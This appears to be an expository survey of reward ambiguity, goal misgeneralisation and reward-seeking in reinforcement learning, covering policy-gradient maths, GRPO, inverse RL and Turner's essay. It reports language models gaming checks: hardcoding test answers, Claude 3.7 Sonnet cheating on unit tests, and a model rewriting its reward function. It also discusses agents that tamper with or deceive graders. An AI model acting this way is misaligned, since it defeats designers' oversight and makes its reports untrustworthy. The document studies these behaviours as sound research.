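Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this argument for trained agents. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. In such an environment, if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the other goal outside training. Their example is an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both the rule of reporting whether the code is correct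 and the rule of reporting what the engineer would say. The two rules give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real methods do favour some of these agents over others, so the proof shows that training could produce the wrong goal, but not that this is likely. The result also uses a broader definition of ambiguity than the numbered argument does. It compares optimal policies rather than reward values, so it includes goals that the recorded rewards would distinguish.

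Experiments confirm that something besides the rewards determines how an agent behaves outside the sample. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The training reward did not specify which object to choose in most of these pairs, yet the agents' choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The network and the training method had in effect supplied the assumption that premise 4 requires, without anyone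 having chosen it.

### Missing entries, wrong rewards and incomplete states

Determining all eight values in the corridor depended on three conditions, each of which can fail: the learner had tried everything, the rewards contained no errors, and the description of the state included everything relevant.

A learner that has only stepped right has observed only four of the eight values. Its record doesn't rule out a reward of 5 for stepping left from cell 3, in which case it would do better to walk back and forth than to take the coin. Further exploration can fill that gap, but not the gaps in the test level, because nothing the agent does in the training level moves the coin. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it during training. To do well from an unreachable starting state, an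 agent may have to generalise to states it could never have encountered in training. Skalse and colleagues note that if two environments have very different reachable states, there is no guarantee about how a reward function learned in one will behave in the other, and its behaviour there will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

A learner can also visit a transition without seeing its reward. In some of the environments in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sees rewards only if it first takes a penalised action, such as pushing a button. Agents using several standard exploration methods avoided the penalty, saw few rewards and settled on poor policies. An agent that deliberately tried every action in every state, including the penalised ones, saw the rewards.

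Errors in the rewards have different consequences depending on whether they are random. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, but accepts an incorrect answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. If its errors depend on nothing else, the average reward for an answer whose true reward is r* is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r*.

If 10% of incorrect answers are marked correct and 20% of correct answers are marked incorrect, incorrect answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.8. The errors have shifted and rescaled the true reward. If the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are unknown, the scale and constant-shift ambiguities return. They are harmless here as long as the rates add up to less than 1, because correct answers then still receive more reward on average, and the averages can be estimated from repeated samples.

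Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors in the training of language models and found that random ones mostly slow learning down. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. But the formula doesn't predict everything, because a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

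Errors that a learner can exploit are much more damaging. In another of the surveyed experiments, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Here the record accurately shows the training reward, but not how that reward differs from what the designer meant to reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the reward for showering is faulty or the reward for baking cakes is. It needs outside information, such as a set of states where the designers have made sure that the sensor works.

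If the state description leaves something out, the record can contain different rewards for the same state and action. For example, if the corridor's states left out the coin's position and the learner trained on both levels, stepping right from cell 4 would earn 1 in one level and 0 in the other.

The contradiction can also stay hidden. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a green goal at one end of the crossbar and a purple goal at the other. A coloured signal at the start indicates which goal gives a reward of 1; the other gives −1. An agent that explores will sometimes reach the green goal after a purple signal, so its record contains evidence that the signal matters. Once it has learned to take a different path for each signal, its location always matches the signal it saw. Location alone then predicts the reward in all its new experience,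 and it can forget the signal. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one path onto the other, performance fell sharply because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

### What exploration reveals and when it stops

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies what an agent's choices reveal in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options that each pay a random reward around a fixed average. If an expert chooses the best option every time, an observer learns only that the other options have lower average rewards.

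Watching the agent while it is still learning can reveal much more, because the point at which it gives up on an option depends on how bad that option is. For two standard learning algorithms, Guo and colleagues recover the average reward of every option from the agent's choices and the average for the best option. With some other algorithms, the choices don't show how much the options differ. Suppose a learner chooses at random between two options for 100 rounds, then spends the next 900 on whichever gave the higher average reward. An observer who sees all 1,000 choices but none of the rewards can tell which option did better, but not by how much. The learner also sees about 50 rewards from each option. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is enough to estimate each average with a standard error of at most about 0.07.

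Even so, rewards give information only about the options the agent has tried. Guo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected error in estimating an inferior option's average reward is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the agent chooses that option. Their proof shows that this limit would remain even if the rewards were observed.

Learners also tend to explore less as they improve. Once the agent in the corridor has learned to walk straight to the coin, each episode adds the same four transitions to its record. Suau and colleagues describe this narrowing as a general feature of reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the algorithms used to train language models reduce the variety of responses the model tries. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*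 (2026) reports that the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of a response became steadily more concentrated during training, and that the responses became more alike.

This narrowing leaves the earlier entries in the record, and they still rule out the same reward functions. The ambiguity about the reward function therefore can't grow, but it may stop shrinking. If the designer opens a side passage with a second coin after the agent has settled into its route, the agent may never enter it and observe the coin's reward. Petrenko and colleagues found that models trained with methods that preserve variety performed better and remained easier to train in new environments.

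### How close the analogy with inverse reinforcement learning is

Langosco and colleagues compare their result with the observer's problem, arguing that a similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when a feature of the environment predicts reward in training but not elsewhere. They connect it with what Amin and Singh call experimental ambiguity, because situations that separate the agent's behavioural objective from the intended one occur only at test time.

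The analogy works well for the coin and the wall. Someone who watches an expert in the training corridor can't tell these two objectives apart, and neither can someone who reads the learner's rewards. A level with the coin elsewhere would help both, much as Amin and Singh's rearranged mazes help their observer.

The analogy is loose in other respects. Langosco and colleagues describe the rival reward functions as ones that produce similar behaviour in training. An observer applies the same test, and a penalty of 1/9 per step passes it in the corridor, although the learner's rewards rule it out. The observer is also uncertain about which objective the agent already has, and can hedge until that becomes clear, whereas in CoinRun the designers know the intended objective, and the trained agent need not be uncertain about anything when it runs past the coin.

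One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments produced the same kind of failure without this ambiguity. An agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Picking up a key never earned anything in training, so the observed rewards rule out a reward for keys. The agent still behaved as though keys were valuable in themselves, so a trained agent can behave as though it has an objective that its training rewards contradict.

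## What gradient updates keep of the reward

The rewards in a learner's record affect the agent only through the training algorithm's changes to its parameters. Different rewards can lead to the same changes, so the trained parameters may reflect less of the reward function than the record does. The difference is easiest to calculate for policy-gradient methods, which include many of the popular algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning.

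### From rewards to parameter changes

Write θ for the agent's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. If p_θ(τ) is the probability that this policy produces the run τ, and G(τ) is the return of that run, the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) G(τ),

where the sum covers all possible runs. A policy-gradient method moves θ a small step in the direction that raises J fastest. This direction is the gradient ∇J, which lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter.

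Nobody can sum over every possible run, but a sample is enough. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain the trick behind REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. By ordinary calculus, the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so ∇p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ). This gives

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) G(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ),

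which is the average of G(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) over the runs the agent makes. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out. After a single run, the algorithm can therefore make the update

Δθ = α G(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ),

where α is the learning rate and the sum covers the steps of the run. The sum gives the direction that makes the actions in the run more likely, and the return scales the step.

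Suppose the agent in the training corridor has one parameter, θ, and steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) in every cell. At θ = 0 it is equally likely to step either way, and each step right adds ½ to the sum of log-probability gradients while each step left subtracts ½. The update to θ is this sum times the return times the learning rate α. Walking straight to the coin gives a sum of 2 and a return of 0.729, so θ rises by 1.458α. A run that bumps into the left-hand wall once and then walks straight to the coin has a sum of 1.5 and a return of 0.656, so θ rises by 0.984α. A run that never reaches the coin leaves θ unchanged. Averaged over all runs, θ rises by 0.328α.

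### Rewards that give identical updates

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state and action. Call the list of weights ω, and let ψ(θ) list the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy π_θ. The expected return is then the weighted sum of these totals. Since the weights do not depend on θ, the average update is

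Δθ = α ∇ψ(θ) ω.

Here ∇ψ(θ) is a table with one row for each parameter and one column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which a feature's total changes as a parameter changes.

By this formula, two lists of weights, ω₁ and ω₂, give the same update whenever ∇ψ(θ)(ω₁ − ω₂) = 0. This means their difference lies in the null space of ∇ψ(θ), the set of vectors it maps to zero. If two agents, one trained with each list, start with the same parameters and the difference lies in the null space of every ∇ψ met during training, each update keeps their parameters equal, so the agents remain identical throughout.

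In the corridor, let one feature be 1 when the agent touches the coin and another be 1 when it touches the right-hand wall. In the training level the agent never touches one without the other, so the two features have equal expected totals under every policy and equal columns in ∇ψ. At θ = 0, ∇ψ is (0.328, 0.328). Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give an update of 0.328α, and so do weights of (3, −2), which reward the coin and penalise the wall.

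A third feature, equal to 1 on every step, shows that updates can also lose information that the record contains. If a run reaches the coin on step T, the discounted coin total is 0.9^(T−1), and the discounted number of steps is 10 − 9 × 0.9^(T−1). The step column is therefore −9 times the coin column. Every update in the training level depends on the three weights only through one number, the coin weight plus the wall weight minus nine times the step weight.

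| Weights (coin, wall, step) | Reward for the step onto the coin | Reward for any other step | Average update at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.328α |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.328α |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.328α |
| (0, 0, −1/9) | −1/9 | −1/9 | 0.328α |
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 3.28α |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The record distinguishes the step penalty from the coin reward, but the average update does not.

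The same method works for any reward function on a finite set of states, with one feature for each state-action pair. The training corridor has eight such pairs, so the record contains eight numbers. If the agent has a separate parameter for each of the four cells, each average update contains only four. Further updates do not supply the other four, because the agent must leave each cell as often as it enters it (after allowing for the discount and the starting cell), so the eight totals must satisfy four equations. The four numbers left undetermined correspond exactly to the changes that potential shaping allows, so these updates determine the reward only as far as a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy does. Pairs that occur only in the test level have columns of zeros, so their rewards have no effect on the updates.

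Training on the coin still teaches the agent to walk right. But rewarding the wall instead would have produced exactly the same agent, given the same starting parameters and random choices. The updates would match on every run, because each run in the training level has equal coin and wall totals. If the totals were equal only on average, which is all the null-space condition requires, updates from individual runs could differ. In the corridor, any preference the trained agent has between coin and wall must come from something other than the designer's choice between those two rewards.

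### Constants, scale and the end of learning

Adding a constant c to the return of every run leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is c times the average of ∇log p_θ(τ), which equals c Σ ∇p_θ(τ). This is zero because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1 for any θ, so their gradients add up to 0. For example, the penalty of 1/9 per step lowers the return of every run in the corridor by 10/9 compared with the coin reward, so both rewards give the same average update. Adding a constant to every step can change the average update when runs differ in length.

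Individual updates depend on the constant. With c = 10, a straight walk to the coin would raise θ by 21.458α instead of 1.458α, and the difference would cancel out only on average over many runs. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, to reduce this noise. Some train a second model to predict returns, and its predictions retain the constant.

The learning rate and the reward weights appear in the update only as a product. A coin worth 10 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same updates as a coin worth 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Someone who sees the updates but not the learning rate can recover at most the ratios between the weights.

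When ∇ψ(θ)ω is zero, the average update is also zero, as it would be if the reward were zero everywhere. Ramponi and colleagues associate a zero gradient with an agent that has become optimal, but learning can also stall much earlier. For example, an agent that almost always steps left in the training corridor hardly ever reaches the coin, so its gradient is close to zero even though its policy is nearly the worst possible.

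### Normalising rewards within a group

Some algorithms deliberately remove constants and scale. Shao and colleagues introduced one of the best known, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek later used it to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a separate model, often about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this cost by sampling a group of responses to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and comparing them with one another. If response i earns reward rᵢ, the algorithm replaces that reward with

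Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

This number, called the advantage, replaces the return in the update. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, as do rewards of 5, 4, 4 and 4.

GRPO normalises rewards separately for each question, so it removes a constant and a scale from each question's rewards. A designer might offer 10 for a correct proof and 1 for a correct sum, hoping the model will concentrate on proofs, but GRPO turns both into the same advantages within a group. Losing this difference could matter, because a model that cannot do everything well may have to give up some performance on one kind of question to do better on another.

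For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive exactly how much each group contributes. If k of N responses are correct, the update equals

√(k(N − k))/N × (average direction for correct responses − average direction for incorrect ones),

where a response's direction is the change in the parameters that makes it more likely. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation. With eight responses it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and 0 when all or none are. A group of eight failures and a group of eight successes thus have the same effect, although their rewards could hardly be more different. The derivation covers the first update after sampling and leaves aside GRPO's other components, including a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which can still change the parameters when the rewards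 do not.

Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. Bay and Yearick used a Llama model's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, compared with 17% of groups of 64. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and larger groups would not help with those as long as its ability stayed the same. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements.

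Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises across questions. If p is the probability of a correct answer, plain REINFORCE raises the average of p. Davis and Recht show that GRPO, with large groups, approximately raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead. A small gain in p then counts more than twice as much on a question the model answers correctly 5% or 95% of the time as on one it answers correctly half the time. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would have the same best policy under both objectives, so the choice matters mainly before the model reaches that policy, or if it never does. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the transformed objective. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, which preserves the scale of the rewards but still subtracts a constant for each question.

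More information disappears when designers add several rewards together before normalising. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all become advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Normalising each reward before adding them distinguishes a response that scores higher on both rewards from one that scores higher on only one. In their mathematics experiments, this change raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3%. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training image-captioning models, proves that normalising the sum discards every trade-off between rewards that leaves the sum unchanged.

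The updates in the corridor also depend only on the sum of the coin and wall weights, but the coin and wall always occur together there. Correctness and good format can occur separately, so other responses may show how much each adds to the reward.

### Watching an agent learn

The bandit results of Guo and colleagues showed that an observer can infer more about the rewards from an agent that is still learning than from a finished expert. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) posed the problem of inferring rewards from a learner for agents that act over many steps. In their example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob may be able to work out the aim of the game from Alice's progress, and eventually play better than either of them.

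Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. It estimates the expected return Q(s, a) of each action if it follows its current policy π₁ afterwards, including the same λ-weighted bonus for randomness that Cao and colleagues assume. It then adopts a new policy π₂ that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). An observer who knows both policies, the dynamics, the discount and λ can calculate a reward that explains the change:

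r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγ × (expected divergence of π₁ from π₂ in the next state).

The reward the observer recovers equals the true reward up to potential shaping. If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the observer can recover it up to a constant. In a small gridworld, Jacq and colleagues started with a learner that scored −19.7 acting at random and 0.72 after one improvement. An agent trained on the reward they recovered from this improvement scored 5.68, the best possible.

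Watching a finished Boltzmann-rational agent would leave the same ambiguity, but here the observer need not wait for the learner to become an expert.

Many learners do not improve in this way. Ramponi and colleagues instead assume that the learner follows the gradient, and their algorithm, LOGEL, inverts the update formula. In the simplest case, the observer sees the learner's parameters before and after each of m updates and knows the learning rates. Let Δₜ be the change at update t. LOGEL looks for the weights that minimise

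Σ ‖Δₜ − αₜ ∇ψₜ ω‖²,

the total squared gap between the observed changes and those that the weights would have produced. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

ω̂ = (Σ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ)⁻¹ Σ αₜ ∇ψₜᵀΔₜ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The inverse exists only if no list of weights except zero lies in the null space of every ∇ψₜ. Ramponi and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the weighted sum of the tables, Σ αₜ∇ψₜ, to have full rank, so that no feature's column is a combination of the others.

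The training corridor fails this condition because the coin and wall columns are equal at every update. For such cases, Ramponi and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights, which makes the solution unique. In the corridor, the penalty would assign about 0.5 each to the coin and the wall. Nothing in the learner's changes supports that answer over (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The observer normally has to estimate each ∇ψₜ from runs. With n runs for each policy, d parameters and q features, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

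(M/μ) √(dq log(2/δ)/n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M is a bound on the size of the tables, δ controls the probability of failure, and μ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that LOGEL inverts, leaving out the learning rates. More runs reduce the whole bound, but more updates reduce only the first term in the last bracket. If a few training levels separated the coin from the wall, μ would be small but positive, and the observer might need many runs to distinguish the two. In the original corridor no positive μ exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

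When the observer sees only runs, LOGEL works in stages:

1. For each stage of learning, it fits policy parameters that make the observed actions as probable as possible, a procedure called behavioural cloning.
2. It estimates ∇ψ for each fitted policy from the same runs.
3. It alternates between finding the best weights for the current learning rates and the best learning rates for the current weights, until neither changes.

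The overall scale of the reward remains unknown, so Ramponi and colleagues normalise both the true and recovered weights before comparing them. LOGEL determines the sign only because it requires positive learning rates, which replaces an assumption about how the agent plans with one about how it learns. An agent that wanted to avoid the coin but always moved its parameters in the wrong direction would make exactly the same changes as one that wanted the coin and moved them in the right direction.

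Ramponi and colleagues first tested LOGEL in a gridworld with five areas, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knew the learner's policy parameters and saw between 5 and 50 runs of each policy. Over 20 repetitions, it could recover the weights from a single update if it had enough runs, but it needed several updates when it had only five runs of 20 steps for each policy. In another test, the observer had to estimate the policy parameters of four kinds of learner. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four, including a Q-learner, which learns the value of actions instead of following a policy gradient. The algorithm from Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner.

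The next experiments used two simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics suite: Hopper, which hops on one leg, and Reacher, an arm that moves towards a target. The learners used PPO, with runs of 2,000 steps, and the observer watched updates 10 to 20 because earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL's reward had two features for Hopper (distance moved and size of the action) and 27 for Reacher. On average over ten repetitions, new agents trained on the recovered rewards performed well in both environments, though they learned more slowly in Reacher. The older method found no effective reward for Hopper.

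Performing well on the task does not require accurate weights. In a preliminary test with a simulated car at a junction, LOGEL correctly gave the largest normalised weight to avoiding crashes, at 0.942 compared with a true value of 0.998. But it gave time a weight of 0.040 instead of 0.0017. The recovered weight on time was therefore about 25 times too high relative to the weight on crashes, which could matter a great deal when the two conflict.

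LOGEL also requires someone to choose suitable features in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network and uses only observed runs. The method groups consecutive runs into bundles, treats each bundle as the work of one policy and trains a network to imitate it. It then trains the reward network to explain how the imitating network's parameters change from one bundle to the next. Because different network weights can produce the same policy, the method uses only the last layer of each imitating network, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

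The test used a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The learner made 5,000 runs, divided into 333 bundles of about 15. Policies trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The first 50 bundles were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. When the imitating network had 32 hidden units instead of the learner's 16, the average fell to 46.9. Across repeated fits, the estimated rewards varied most in cells that the learner rarely visited, as expected if those rewards had little effect on the updates.

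Larger bundles give more data for each policy but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the imitation's squared error that reflects both effects. One of its terms is 4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ), where B is the number of runs in a bundle and ε is the most the policy can change between runs. With their settings of B = 15 and γ = 0.999, this term is about 56,000ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00002. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the grid experiment rather than the theorem.

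Both methods assume that the observer sees the learner's states and actions in order, can model its policy with adjustable parameters and knows that it learns by following the gradient. Sivakumar and colleagues also assume a small, known learning rate, whereas LOGEL can estimate the rate up to the overall scale. LOGEL's success with the Q-learner suggests that it can sometimes work even when the learner doesn't follow the gradient, but a person learning a game may depart from gradient learning in ways nobody has modelled.

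*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much weaker the assumptions can be. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average reward approaches that of the best policy. The observer can then predict which action is best by copying the learner's latest choice. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is some no-regret learner for which the average error never shrinks to zero. A learner might abandon a poor option so quickly that the observer can't tell from its choices how poor the option was.

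The observer can do better if the learner chooses among options Boltzmann-rationally and its reward estimates converge to the true values. The learner then keeps making mistakes at rates that depend on the rewards. An observer who knows the learner's rationality parameter and the sum of all the rewards can estimate each reward by counting how often the learner chooses each option.

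## Whether the agent comes to pursue the reward it received

A trained reinforcement learning agent may not try to maximise its training reward, although textbooks often describe it as doing so. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are an example. If trained agents always pursued their training reward, a designer would know their behavioural objective in advance. Researchers still disagree about how often trained agents pursue their training reward, and about what would count as evidence that they do.

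### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming something the agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather press the button that issues its rewards than put rubbish in the bin. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

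The return only scales or reverses each REINFORCE update, whose direction otherwise depends on the computations that produced the actions. The agent does not have to receive the reward as an input or store any information about it. For example, the one-parameter agent in the training corridor learns to step right, even though it has nowhere to store information about reward.

Training therefore strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions. In the robot, these might recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. Training would also strengthen a computation that predicts reward and acts on the prediction, but only if the robot already had one and it helped to produce the action. Turner compares this with a robot trained in a blue room. People would not expect that robot to start out reasoning that tidying up will lead to the wall being blue, and he sees no better reason to expect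 it to start out reasoning about reward.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. In the training corridor, the agent might therefore come to pursue the coin, the wall or reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people mainly pursue other things. Turner's argument shows that selection need not produce agents that pursue reward, but it gives no reason to think such agents are less likely than the alternatives.

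Some theorems guarantee that an agent will learn an optimal policy, but they typically require it to keep trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. People don't try everything, and can go through life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

His last premise concerns an agent that already cares about tidy rooms and then learns how its training works. Pressing the reward button would reinforce button-pressing, and the agent would end up tidying less, so an agent that foresaw this would not press it. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires the agent to have stable aims, to understand its training accurately, and to have acquired those aims before it learned about reward.

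The first premises are enough to show that an agent can do well in training without representing or wanting reward. Turner also needs the later premises for his prediction that trained agents will not *primarily* value reward. He allows that they may have weaker, secondary desires for reward, as he thinks many people do.

Turner also sees reward functions as schedules for reinforcing behaviour, whereas designers usually read them as statements of how good each outcome is. Reward shaping supports his view, because a designer who adds a bonus for reaching cell 4 of the corridor may only want the agent to learn faster, without valuing cell 4 at all.

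### A bandit whose payoffs swap

Suppose a two-armed bandit gives a reward of 1 for the left arm and 0 for the right. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, soon chooses left almost every time. If the designer stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left and receives almost no reward. If training restarts, the network relearns only slowly. For a one-parameter agent that chooses right with probability p, the average update towards the right arm is now αp(1 − p). That is 0.25α when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001α when p is 0.001, so relearning begins about 250 times more slowly than the original learning did.

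This network fits Turner's account well. But suppose the designer uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one round to the next, and gives it its past choices and rewards as inputs. The designer trains it with REINFORCE on many games in which the payoffs sometimes swap, then fixes its parameters. After a swap, this network fails a few times and then changes arms without further training.

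The number of failures the agent should tolerate depends on how reliable the arms are. Suppose the better arm pays out 80% of the time, the worse arm pays out 20% of the time, and the arms have a 1% chance of swapping before each round. If the left arm starts out better, a failure on it is four times as likely after a swap as before one. An agent that was sure the left arm was better should still think a swap slightly less likely than not after three failures in a row. After a fourth, a swap is more than three times as likely as no swap. A well-trained network would behave roughly as if it had done this calculation.

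REINFORCE trained both networks only by adjusting their parameters, so we cannot tell from a description of the training algorithm whether the trained system responds to reward. But the recurrent network's objective is still uncertain. If someone falsified its inputs to show a reward of 1 for every left choice, it would keep choosing left. This could be because it aims to see high numbers, or because it aims to choose the better arm and falsely believes that is the left one.

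Other systems optimise reward more explicitly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is rewarded for the result of the game, and it searches ahead for moves with the best estimated result. A chatbot that drafts several answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest also chooses by reward. And if an agent never stops learning, its behaviour will tend to follow changes in the reward over time, even if it never represents reward.

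The most important objection for current systems is that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, from a large amount of text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. Even in its first episode, a model can therefore reason about what the grader will check, and training will strengthen that reasoning if it leads to a better score. The comparison with blue walls fails here because thinking about the grader, unlike thinking about wall colour, helps on many different tasks.

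### What Turner retracted and what he kept

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. Asked whether this refuted his essay, Turner replied in December 2025 that it did not. He thinks the term "reward hacking" conflates two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way of producing work that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner considers nearly all the observed cheating to be specification gaming. He also cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

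He does retract his 2022 assumption that agents would form their aims before they knew what reward was, and now accepts that language models know it from the start. Partly for this reason, he thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then. He gives two other reasons. Models may imitate the stereotype, common in their training text, of a clever AI that always seeks reward. And giving a model particular priorities has proved easier than he expected, so someone could probably build a reward optimiser on purpose.

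Turner still maintains that reward is not an agent's aim by definition, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce systems that mainly optimise reward. He argued about the first claim with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom he understood to say in a talk that trained policies maximise reward by default. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that the two were talking about different things. Training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, but the policy it finds may pursue something else.

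To make his position testable, Turner specified what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Across varied tasks, it chooses more reward without task completion over task completion without more reward, more than 70% of the time.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
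- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, would fail only if the first failed and there was also good evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about AI. Reproducing it in a model whose training text never mentioned AI would be such evidence.

These conditions are demanding enough to exclude a model that always did what it thought its grader preferred but never tampered with the grader or deceived it. Yet such a model's behaviour would depend heavily on reward, and designers would want to know about it. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's aim, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests as an example. Turner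 considers the same model's corner-cutting to be specification gaming. He concedes that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

### Why varied training does not rule out reward-seeking

A designer who suspects that an agent is pursuing the wall instead of the coin can train it on levels where the coin is away from the wall. This does not work for an agent that aims to do whatever earns reward. Its objective is the training reward itself, so no training level can distinguish it from an agent that pursues the coin.

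| Level | Return for a coin-seeker | Return for a wall-seeker | Return for an informed reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin pays | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Test level, coin pays | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Test level, faulty program pays for the wall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A reward-seeker that knows what earns reward will earn as much as the agent the designer wants when the reward is right, and more when it is wrong. No set of training levels can therefore put it at a disadvantage. If it is mistaken about what earns reward, it will lose reward, but training may then correct its belief about the grader and leave its aim unchanged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) raises this as a reason to worry about standard alignment training.

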